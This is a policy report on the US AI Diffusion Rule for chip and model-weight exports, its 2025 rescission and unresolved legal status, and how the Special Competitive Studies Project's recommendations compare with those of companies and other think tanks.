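# The Special Competitive Studies Project on the AI Diffusion Rule and Its Replacement

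## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and why it was dropped

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a US think tank that advises on artificial intelligence, other emerging technologies and national security, and its main concern is competition with China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. It is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's philanthropic Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission that Schmidt also chaired. The commission dissolved on 1 October, and Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. Much of the commission's staff joined SCSP, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who now runs the think tank. SCSP's stated purpose is to recommend ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI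 changes the economy, security and society.

In 2025 SCSP gave its view on what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that the Biden administration published in its last week in office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips or the weights of some AI models (the numbers, set by training, that encode what a model can do) anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was dropping the rule.

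### The controls the rule built on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items and decides which destinations require a licence for each. The controls cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also apply to many goods made abroad with American technology or software, which is why US law can apply to a chip manufactured in Taiwan.

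A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which starts from a presumption of approval or denial, depending on the item and the buyer. A licence exception lets the company skip the application if it meets set conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern and to companies based in them. At the time, it worried that even a small number of chips could help a hostile military. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a concern about large quantities of chips in any country. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so whoever controls the large clusters can decide who builds such models. BIS also cited reports of diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or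 country barred from having it. Chinese companies were reportedly buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries.

BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models, and the means of making them, away from China and other arms-embargoed states. It also wanted trusted users abroad to benefit from AI, and it accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters overseas to stay ahead. BIS said that slowing the spread of each generation of models would leave time to understand the risks before the next one arrived.

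### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination, with exceptions. How easily a buyer could qualify for an exception depended on where it was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese.

Commentators sorted countries into tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying once that they would not pass them on to outsiders or rent them out for training frontier models. Tier 3, as the law firm Perkins Coie set it out, was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea,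 which remained under the strict rules already in place.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Poland, Portugal and Greece, which belong to both NATO and the European Union. Buyers in these countries had several routes to chips, and which one made sense depended on the size of the order.

Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive chips with a combined processing performance of up to 26.9 million units a year, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS judged this well below what a frontier model requires. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. Distributors could not use the allowance. The exporter had to get a certificate from the buyer and send it to BIS. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*,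 created a code for declaring these shipments in the government's export-filing system.

Larger orders went through ordinary licensing, with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap. After that BIS would refuse.

### What the country cap would buy

The rule capped each Tier 2 country at a total of 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, from 2025 through 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. Reuters's *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same figure for Nvidia's H200, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that the two chips have equal processing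 performance.

Dividing the cap by the figure for one chip gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

People usually quote this as "50,000 H100-equivalents," meaning the computing power that 50,000 H100 chips would supply.

Faster chips use up the allowance sooner. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's next-generation B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the liquid-cooled version in the GB200 system at 2,500 trillion.

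| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,840 | about 49,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 21,900 |
| GB200 version | 40,000 | 19,750 |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.44 years, a trend steady enough to project. After three years, a new chip would be about 4.2 times as fast (2^(3 ÷ 1.44)), so the same cap would allow less than a quarter as many chips.

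Every row of the table represents the same total computing power, so a country with 19,750 of the newest chips has as much as one with 49,900 H100s. But a country at the cap would fall behind everyone else, because the cap is fixed while the clusters that train leading models keep growing. BIS built that growth into a different part of the rule, the allowance for approved data-centre companies, which was to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The cap for a whole country was larger than the allowance for one such company in the first quarter of 2025, but would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027.

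A government that promised to protect the chips to American standards could get as much as double its country's cap, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chips no longer counted toward the cap if they broke or their owners resold them or moved them elsewhere, and chips exported before 2025 did not count either.

### Data centres run by trusted operators

Anyone who wanted to build on a large scale in Tier 2 needed to become a "validated end user", a company that BIS vets in advance so that it can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule divided this status into two types.

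Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 on a single approval. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. These percentages would have mattered much more to a large cloud provider than the country caps, which did not apply to it.

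Companies from Tier 2 could also get National status, for one country at a time. Each approved company could install up to 633 million TPP in a country by the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS set these limits to stay roughly twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected a frontier model to need. Chips installed under this status did not count against the country's cap, so several approved companies could operate in a country that had already reached it.

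To meet the rule's security conditions, an approved operator had to comply with the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud services, keep windows out of its server rooms, vet its staff for ties to arms-embargoed governments, remove its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and account for its chips twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would check that chips had not left the country. The rule gave the example of timing replies between a chip and secure servers nearby. Signals travel at a known maximum speed, so a quick reply means the chip cannot be far away. This is a simple form of location verification, meaning any technical method of checking that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be.

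### Closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights under export control for the first time, because a thief who copies the weights has the model without needing the chips that trained it, and can quickly send the copy anywhere. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training used 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

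Applications outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Companies based in Tier 1 could still store their own weights in a Tier 2 country if the site met the main security conditions. The rule did not restrict selling access to a model over the internet, so an American developer could have run a frontier model in a Brazilian data centre and sold access to Brazilian customers, but it could not have given the weights to a Brazilian company. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US law.

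The rule did not control open-weight models, which anyone can download. BIS reasoned that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The threshold for control would have risen each time a stronger open model came out.

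### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule's new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another BIS statement calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start.

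The country lists support the diplomatic complaint. The rule put Poland, a NATO member, in the same class as most of the world. The charge of complexity is also fair. The rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a Tier 2 buyer had to work out which of several overlapping allowances applied. The harm to innovation is harder to judge because the announcement offered no estimate and the main requirements never took effect. In January, BIS had forecast a modest 800 extra filings, but that figure doesn't measure lost sales or the cost of securing a data centre.

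The two administrations' aims were closer than their language suggests. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had described its own purpose in similar terms.

The law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. All three explained how BIS interpreted existing controls.

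One BIS document was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) traces it to the "catch-all" controls, under which an otherwise permitted transaction can need a licence if the parties know that it serves a forbidden use or user, such as a foreign military-intelligence service. BIS warned that training a model for such a customer could trigger these controls.

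Another guidance document gave advice on preventing diversion. Kharon, a company that sells risk data, took it to mean that firms must look for hidden Chinese ownership among their customers and check what buyers say about themselves and their plans.

The remaining document dealt with advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules that apply to it. If Huawei's chips were made with American technology and without the necessary licence, buying or using one could be an offence. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported flatly that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US controls. BIS updated its press release within days, and the version on its website warns only of "the risks" of using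 them.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the package opened up work with countries the rule would have limited, but left companies with more checking to do themselves. Sellers took over much of the work of identifying bad buyers from licensing officers.

### Announced, unenforced and still on the books

The press release announced a rescission and said that BIS had told its officers not to enforce the rule. Neither step repealed the rule, because repeal requires a new regulation published in the Federal Register. BIS said it planned to issue that regulation along with a replacement.

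BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The rule would have rescinded only "portions" of the framework, based on the government's published agenda.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, then examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026, found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission. In July 2026, the rule's Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still pointed to a planned rulemaking titled "Rescinding: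 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

GAO went further and held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion, as a prosecutor might. GAO answered that an open-ended promise not to enforce a regulation against any company changes what companies have to do. By law, an agency must submit such a policy to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down.

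Exporters still face some risk because the rule is unenforced but has not been repealed. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, so a later administration could in principle pursue a shipment made in 2025 without the licence the rule required. The company could reply that it had relied on the government's own press release. General Prohibition 10 can also extend the risk to anyone who later knowingly deals in the same chips.

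## What SCSP recommended

SCSP's most direct comment on the AI Diffusion Rule was a footnote in *International Techno-Economic Order* (2025), one of the policy memos it wrote for the incoming Trump administration in January 2025. The memo called for "a new global licensing regime for GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing. SCSP wanted the regime to keep adversaries from building weapons systems and frontier models that need large clusters of chips, while giving "trustworthy countries" access. It noted in the footnote that the Commerce Department had just issued a rule that "aims to do this", and added that the limits on the number and performance of chips would need regular updating as AI's hardware needs changed.

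SCSP had at most a week to study the rule. The web version, *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, predates Trump's inauguration and cites a White House statement of 14 January, the day after Commerce issued the rule. SCSP evidently shared the rule's aim and accepted worldwide licensing as a way to achieve it. It gave no opinion on the tiers, the country caps or the limits on cloud companies.

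SCSP also wanted the United States to design new export controls with its closest allies, through "Chokepoint Coalitions" of countries that control a critical step in making a technology. It cited the Netherlands and Japan, which had reportedly agreed in 2023 to join Washington in restricting chip technology for China. BIS, by contrast, wrote the AI Diffusion Rule as an American regulation and relied on the reach of US law.

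Readers have to reconstruct what SCSP would have put in the rule's place from these memos, a 2022 report and two statements from July 2025. In one of those statements, a newsletter titled *Winning the AI Race*, SCSP's chief executive, Bajraktari, welcomed the White House's new AI Action Plan and described how it matched SCSP's earlier advice. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, and the earlier documents support some of his descriptions better than others.

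### Access: a ladder of allies

Bajraktari wrote that SCSP had long supported a "tiered-strategy for alliance cooperation". SCSP's 2025 *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners* set out that strategy. It proposed judging countries across a range of technologies by their scientific ability, resources, security practices and political alignment.

SCSP recommended that the most capable and secure partners work together on the most sensitive technologies, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. Its model was the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It thought allies could contribute electricity as well as expertise. Japan had more than 20 gigawatts of idle nuclear capacity and Canada had plenty of hydropower, and both could power very large computing clusters.

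Friendly countries with weaker security or fewer resources would get a more limited offer, which SCSP called "AGI for Peace". The name comes from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, under which countries that agreed not to pursue nuclear weapons got American help with civilian nuclear technology. SCSP suggested giving these countries models with built-in safeguards, or applications that did not expose the model's weights. Its examples included tools for running power grids, detecting disease and spotting anomalies in public spending. In return, the countries might cooperate on non-proliferation subjects "yet to be determined".

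Less sensitive technology, such as farming and health applications, could go to a wider group. SCSP worried about countries like Jordan, a major American defence partner where Huawei was helping to build the digital economy. It wanted the alliance to train people in such countries and sometimes to provide cloud computing or advanced data centres. Partners could then get more sensitive technology as their abilities improved.

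Like the AI Diffusion Rule, SCSP's approach would have let less trusted countries use advanced models without holding the weights. But the rule applied one country list to every advanced chip, while SCSP's approach could rank the same country differently for different technologies. The rule put India in Tier 2, for example, but SCSP named it among the partners with strengths in advanced networks.

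The bigger difference is that SCSP's tiers were a plan for sharing technology and doing research together, and did not determine how many chips a country could buy. For export controls, SCSP referred readers to the techno-economic memo, where the only test was whether a country was trustworthy. SCSP did not explicitly tie a country's tier to its licensing terms, though doing so would be natural.

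The ranking of partners by how much sensitive technology they could safely receive is also newer than the newsletter suggests, as it came in the 2025 memo. The pooling that Bajraktari described was already in *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), which urged allies to pool their strengths and proposed a "DemTech Alliance" of leading technology countries. That report also treated allies separately from "swing states", which did not want to commit to either American or Chinese technology.

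### Diversion: tougher enforcement, borrowed tools

Bajraktari also said SCSP had supported "novel enforcement of compute export controls" since its inception. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The claim is hard to take literally, because SCSP began in October 2021 and published its major report in September 2022, but BIS didn't issue its first general rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022.

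In its 2022 report, SCSP called for tougher export controls in general, arguing that the existing ones were failing to stop advanced technology from reaching China. It wanted the Commerce Department to control more emerging technologies, as a 2018 law required, and to close gaps in the licensing policy for Chinese companies such as Huawei. It also called for a new multilateral regime that would build on the controls the United States and its allies had just coordinated against Russia.

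In that report, SCSP proposed extending the "rebuttable presumption" in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act to other high-risk dealings, such as partnerships with organisations tied to the Chinese military. Under the Act, American customs officials presume that goods linked to China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. The American party in these other dealings would likewise have to prove that the activity did not harm national security. SCSP did not suggest applying the principle to chip exports, but doing so could have had real consequences for diversion. A seller with a suspicious customer would have to prove that the sale was safe, whereas normally the government has to find the problem.

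SCSP did not always focus on chip controls. In its action plan for compute and microelectronics, it set export controls aside and concentrated on how to lead in the technology. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that challenged assumptions about America's lead, SCSP devoted a podcast episode to it, *National Security Implications of DeepSeek Models*. The episode notes call for an approach "beyond export controls", including better defences for American AI infrastructure.

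SCSP's memos on trade and allies do not propose location verification for chips or end-use monitoring, which means checking after a sale what the buyer is doing with the goods. BIS had discussed location checks in the AI Diffusion Rule, which SCSP cited in January, and gave the example of timing a chip's replies. In the AI Action Plan, the White House later told the Commerce Department and two White House bodies to work with industry and "explore" using location features on advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025).

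Bajraktari credited both measures to the Action Plan and said they aligned with SCSP's advice on keeping sensitive technology from adversaries. That is accurate, but it shows only that SCSP supported the measures, not that it proposed them. He also cited SCSP's March 2025 response to the White House's request for comments on the plan. He credited the response with advice on innovation and computing infrastructure, but did not connect it to either enforcement measure.

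### Promotion: the tech package

The newsletter's account is best supported on export promotion. The White House wanted to sell allies full-stack export packages, which bundle American chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models and applications. Bajraktari traced this to SCSP's 2022 call for a "tech package" to compete with China's, and the 2022 report does contain the idea, with considerable detail on how to carry it out.

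China was selling governments its own bundle of 5G networks, cloud services, payment systems and surveillance technology through its Digital Silk Road programme, with official Chinese financing. SCSP counted at least 16 countries that had signed formal agreements to take part. It thought American diplomats had focused too heavily on 5G equipment when Beijing was offering the whole system. It recommended that the United States and its allies offer the swing states a package of financing, digital infrastructure, applications and services.

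SCSP proposed a government centre to put such deals together by looking for opportunities abroad, helping companies structure their bids and lining up financing. It also proposed giving two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, broader powers to fund digital projects, including cheap loans and deals in richer countries. SCSP suggested changing the definition of "made in America" to better account for American intellectual property in an ally's product. It warned against generic offers, since a thinly populated country might find satellite networks more useful than 5G.

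SCSP's 2022 proposal is connected to the idea of a full-stack export package, but less directly than Bajraktari's description suggests. The 2022 package could combine products from several allied countries, with one supplying the cloud services and another the 5G equipment, and SCSP said Washington should prefer that a contract go to an allied company over a Chinese one. A full-stack export package is built around American products. The 2022 proposal also focused on networks and digital services, with AI chips and models playing little part.

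By January 2025 SCSP had moved closer to the later policy. In the techno-economic memo, SCSP argued that the United States had lacked an exportable alternative to Chinese 5G but was much better placed in cloud computing. It wanted the government to support American cloud providers with export financing, tax incentives and diplomatic help in markets where Chinese companies were competing. SCSP kept the allied approach in the allies memo, where it proposed an allies-only "Strategic Competition Bank" that closely resembles the "DemTech Bank" of 2022.

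When the Action Plan came out, SCSP again emphasised promotion. Its press release praised allies' adoption of American models, hardware and standards, and did not mention export controls (SCSP, 2025).

### Where control and promotion conflict

SCSP had a reasonable case for both restricting American technology and offering it abroad. In *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the summary chapter of the 2022 report, SCSP complained that weak limits on investment and sensitive exports were helping to pay for China's military modernisation. It also recognised that most countries did not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, and would need good alternatives at a competitive price. If the United States only restricted technology, those countries would still have a Chinese offer but no American one.

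Promotion can also make controls easier to maintain. Under "AGI for Peace", a country would get useful technology in return for cooperating on non-proliferation, and could lose access if it let that technology leak. Controls might help promotion too, because if China is short of advanced chips, it has less computing power to offer foreign customers. Both effects depend on America having a clearly better product. If Chinese systems become good enough for most buyers, the threat of losing American access matters much less, and buyers of American technology still have to deal with the licensing.

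That is a serious difficulty because the controls make the product worse for the buyer. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the rule governed where countries could use chips and how they had to secure them, as well as how many they could buy. A Chinese seller does not have to impose such conditions. SCSP's proposal to offer applications without weights has a similar problem, since DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights.

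SCSP also warned in 2022 that countries relying on Chinese digital infrastructure gave Beijing political leverage over them, and compared this to dependence on foreign energy. Three years later Bajraktari welcomed measures that strengthened America's position as a "chokepoint power" in AI. A swing state could fairly object that this gives Washington the same kind of leverage. SCSP distinguished the two cases on the grounds that Chinese companies answer to autocrats and not to the rule of law. That may not reassure a buyer who watched one administration write the AI Diffusion Rule and the next stop enforcing it without repealing it.

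SCSP was also unclear about where the computing power should go. In the techno-economic memo, it proposed an "American Data Center Dominance Initiative" to make the United States the world's computing hub, with federal help on power, water and permits. In the allies memo, it was interested in running large clusters on Japanese and Canadian electricity and building data centres for countries that might otherwise turn to China. A government could do some of each, but chips are scarce enough that it would need a rule for dividing them.

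Bajraktari's newsletter cited another SCSP memo, *Future Tech Transition* (2025), as having stressed the urgency of large-scale computing infrastructure, but he probably meant the techno-economic memo. The infrastructure projects in *Future Tech Transition* are bioreactors, new energy systems and satellite or high-altitude networks. The memo lists advanced compute among the technologies in which America should lead, but it proposes no data centres and does not discuss chip exports.

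### What SCSP left open

A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule would have needed a country list, and SCSP did not supply one. Its principles also conflict on how to treat some of the most important countries. In the techno-economic memo, SCSP summed up its trade policy as "free trade for free nations; managed trade for autocracies". Jordan is a monarchy whose king holds extensive powers, so the slogan would seem to call for managed trade. Yet SCSP used Jordan as its example of a partner that America should not lose to Huawei. The same problem is larger for the United Arab Emirates, which wants far more chips. SCSP also advised Washington in 2022 to tone down its talk of democracy when courting swing states, which is hard to do if freedom is the test for buying chips.

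SCSP also said that the thresholds would need regular updating but gave no numbers, schedule or measure that would trigger a change. Its stated goal of keeping them effective could justify either raising or lowering them. Growth in training clusters is a reason to raise a fixed cap, but if developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips, the same cap becomes too high and should come down.

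On licence terms, SCSP asked for "strong security protocols" from partners that worked on sensitive technology. It did not say how a data-centre operator would meet that standard, whether American officials or the host government would inspect the site, or what a country would lose if its chips went missing.

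## How industry and other think tanks compared

Companies and other think tanks were more specific than SCSP about which countries should get AI chips, how many, and on what terms. Most of their proposals on access date from the four months between the rule's publication and the announcement that the Trump administration was dropping it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before that announcement, set out three aims a replacement would have to balance. Control means keeping the most powerful AI systems in the United States and a few close allies. Promotion means selling American AI products abroad. Leverage means using chips to bargain with other governments, for example by pressing the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries.

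Carnegie considered what would happen if the administration pursued one aim at the expense of the others. Extreme control would mean restricting even allies. American cloud companies would lose foreign customers and access to electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway, while Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Extreme promotion, with no controls outside the arms-embargoed countries, would let smuggling continue and give up bargaining power. If the administration relied on leverage and negotiated with every country separately, it would not have enough officials. Four departments can review each licence application, and the Biden administration spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Carnegie concluded that a revised system of tiers was best.

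SCSP's advice includes all three aims, with licensing for control, the "tech package" for promotion and "AGI for Peace" for leverage. But it did not say which aim should give way when they conflict, the question the others disagreed on most.

### Access

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to keep the rule and tighten it. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it asked the Commerce Department to leave the rule in force while amending it, arguing that Chinese companies would use any pause to stockpile chips. Those companies had placed $16 billion of orders for Nvidia's H20 chip before Washington restricted it.

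Anthropic asked for these changes to the access rules:

- Tier 2 countries with good security could move up or receive more chips, possibly by signing agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign such an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop their companies working with the Chinese military.
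- The licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s, a $40 million order, would fall. Anthropic left the new figure to the government's End-User Review Committee.

OpenAI also wanted to keep three tiers, but with far fewer countries in the middle. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed putting countries in Tier 1 if they committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a fairly low risk of diversion. Tier 2 would contain only countries that had previously failed to stop diversion, and they would have a clear route to Tier 1. OpenAI wanted to replace the country caps with security requirements for data centres, which could include a ban on Huawei's Ascend chips and on work for the military or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries. A country with a clean record that refused to commit to the democratic principles would not fit the definition of Tier 1 or Tier 2.

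The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). The paper proposed keeping cap-like limits on countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and making it easy to export small quantities of chips everywhere else.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wanted to give countries priority according to their policies. Its comment on the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed criteria such as how well they screened foreign investment, whether their export controls matched America's, and how they protected university research. These resemble the criteria SCSP proposed for ranking allies, but FDD tied them to chip licences. FDD filed its comment two days after Commerce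 announced the rule's rescission. The next day, FDD (2025) still argued that the controls, though rigid, would probably have done much to keep leading AI technology from China.

Carnegie wanted to add Israel, Switzerland and the remaining European Union countries, including Poland, to the favoured group, and to give India a higher cap. It also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance to about 300 H100-equivalents, because a buyer could set up several shell organisations and collect an allowance for each. The cut would have been temporary, since the allowance would then double every year for three years to 2,400, more than the original 1,700.

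Others thought the rule would drive partners away. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that foreign sales pay for the next generation of American chips, and that countries that cannot buy enough American chips will look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a technology think tank, also warned against making countries choose between Washington and Beijing.

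Brookings also pointed out that an approved cloud company could use up most of its 25 per cent allowance outside Tier 1 by reaching the 7 per cent limit in three countries (21 per cent in total), leaving little for the other 150 or so. The shortage would have been less severe than this suggests, because buyers could also order chips directly under their country's cap. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that more than 75 per cent of AI data-centre capacity was already in Tier 1, so the industry as a whole was within the limit, but individual companies were at greater risk of exceeding theirs. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7 per cent limit.

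In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) answered the claim that buyers would turn to China by arguing that China could not make enough AI chips for itself, let alone equip the Gulf states. Later figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP) support this. It cited estimates of 200,000 to 805,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025, and put the American figure at roughly 11 million by projecting from 2023.

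CSIS had already accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. It was more worried about a "Third Way", in which Tier 2 countries would develop modest chips of their own and rely on open models, many of them Chinese. Egan replies that wanting independence is not enough. Governments have long talked about buying their critical minerals outside China but have not managed it at scale, and a new chip supply chain would be expensive. This argument is good for hardware but weaker for models, because countries can download them for free.

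How much any of this matters depends on how quickly AI advances. CSIS acknowledged that Washington might accept alienating Tier 2 countries if it thought artificial general intelligence was two or three years away. Anthropic thought powerful AI could be 18 to 36 months away, so it had much less reason to worry about what Brazil or India might build in the 2030s.

SCSP was closer to the organisations that wanted the rule amended than to those that wanted it withdrawn. Its call for regular updates to the chip limits matches a CSIS proposal to revise the caps annually. CSIS went further and proposed a "Tier 2A", with higher caps and faster approvals, for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

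### What the companies stood to gain

Nvidia had the most obvious commercial interest, because a worldwide licensing system threatened much of its business. It held more than 80 per cent of the GPU market, according to Fortune (2025), and a second Fortune article (2025) reported that it earned more abroad than in the United States, with 17 per cent of its revenue coming from China.

Cloud companies had mixed interests. Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule, which would have limited where they could build. But CSIS expected the rule to push customers in Tier 2 countries towards large American cloud providers, because local data-centre companies would struggle to get approval and could not leave expensive buildings empty while they waited. Brookings feared that the approved companies would become a cartel and lobby to keep newcomers out.

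Anthropic sells access to models and needs chips to train and run them. It said in its comment that limited supply was already holding back American laboratories, and that in the near term there would not be enough chips and electrical equipment to build both at home and overseas. Limits on foreign purchases would therefore leave more for companies like Anthropic and slow Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. OpenAI had similar reasons to want Chinese rivals restricted, but it put more weight on sales in its proposal. Lehane recommended applying a "commercial growth lens" to export policy and dividing the world by addressable market.

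globalcyberstrategies, in *What Comes After the AI Diffusion Rule*, argued that some companies talk about national security mainly to sell their own priorities to the government. That is a good reason to check their evidence, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Anthropic, for instance, cited research showing that since late 2021 the computing power used to train Chinese models had grown threefold a year, against fivefold for American ones, and credited export controls. The slowdown began almost a year before BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, so those controls cannot be the whole explanation.

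### Diversion

Anthropic and Egan both wanted more money for BIS. Egan reported that the bureau's licensing workload had doubled in a decade while its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. BIS had $57 million a year for enforcement, and journalists had found one smuggled shipment of chips worth almost twice that. Egan also cited an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024.

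Anthropic's smuggling examples vary in quality. In one, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million. These were clearly not frontier AI chips, since they averaged about $226 each, while Anthropic's figures for the licence-free allowance imply roughly $23,500 for an H100. In a more relevant case, prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic said contained Nvidia chips meant for DeepSeek.

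More inspectors would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that legally stay abroad. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. CNAS preferred to keep the rule's controls on model weights, which it thought effectively dealt with remote access. If the administration dropped them, CNAS wanted licences to require cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

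IFP proposed a longer set of conditions in its comment on the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department scheme that promotes full-stack export packages. The conditions would apply to packages that gave foreign countries direct access to large amounts of computing power. Exporting companies would have to submit a security plan, keep the hardware at an agreed site, record its location and tell BIS about any resale. BIS could inspect the site and the records. FDD was more concerned about hackers, and wanted the cybersecurity standards for approved data centres to also cover the centres' contractors and communications links.

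Chip tracking was another option. Egan supported building chips so that exporters could verify their location, but said the technology needed more development and testing, which the Defense Department's research agency should fund. IFP, in a comment first submitted five months later, said Nvidia had already put location verification into its Blackwell chips. It wanted to require the checks only for high-risk destinations, such as known smuggling routes through Malaysia and Indonesia. OpenAI suggested hardware protections for buyers in its smaller Tier 2. CSIS proposed an automated reporting system that would show BIS where computing power was going.

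A location check can reveal that a chip has left Malaysia, and a customer check can reveal that someone in Beijing is using it remotely, but neither can detect both. A replacement for the rule would have needed both checks, and SCSP's memos on trade and allies proposed neither. The "rebuttable presumption" in its 2022 report would have been stricter on sellers than most of these ideas if SCSP had applied it to chips.

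### Promotion

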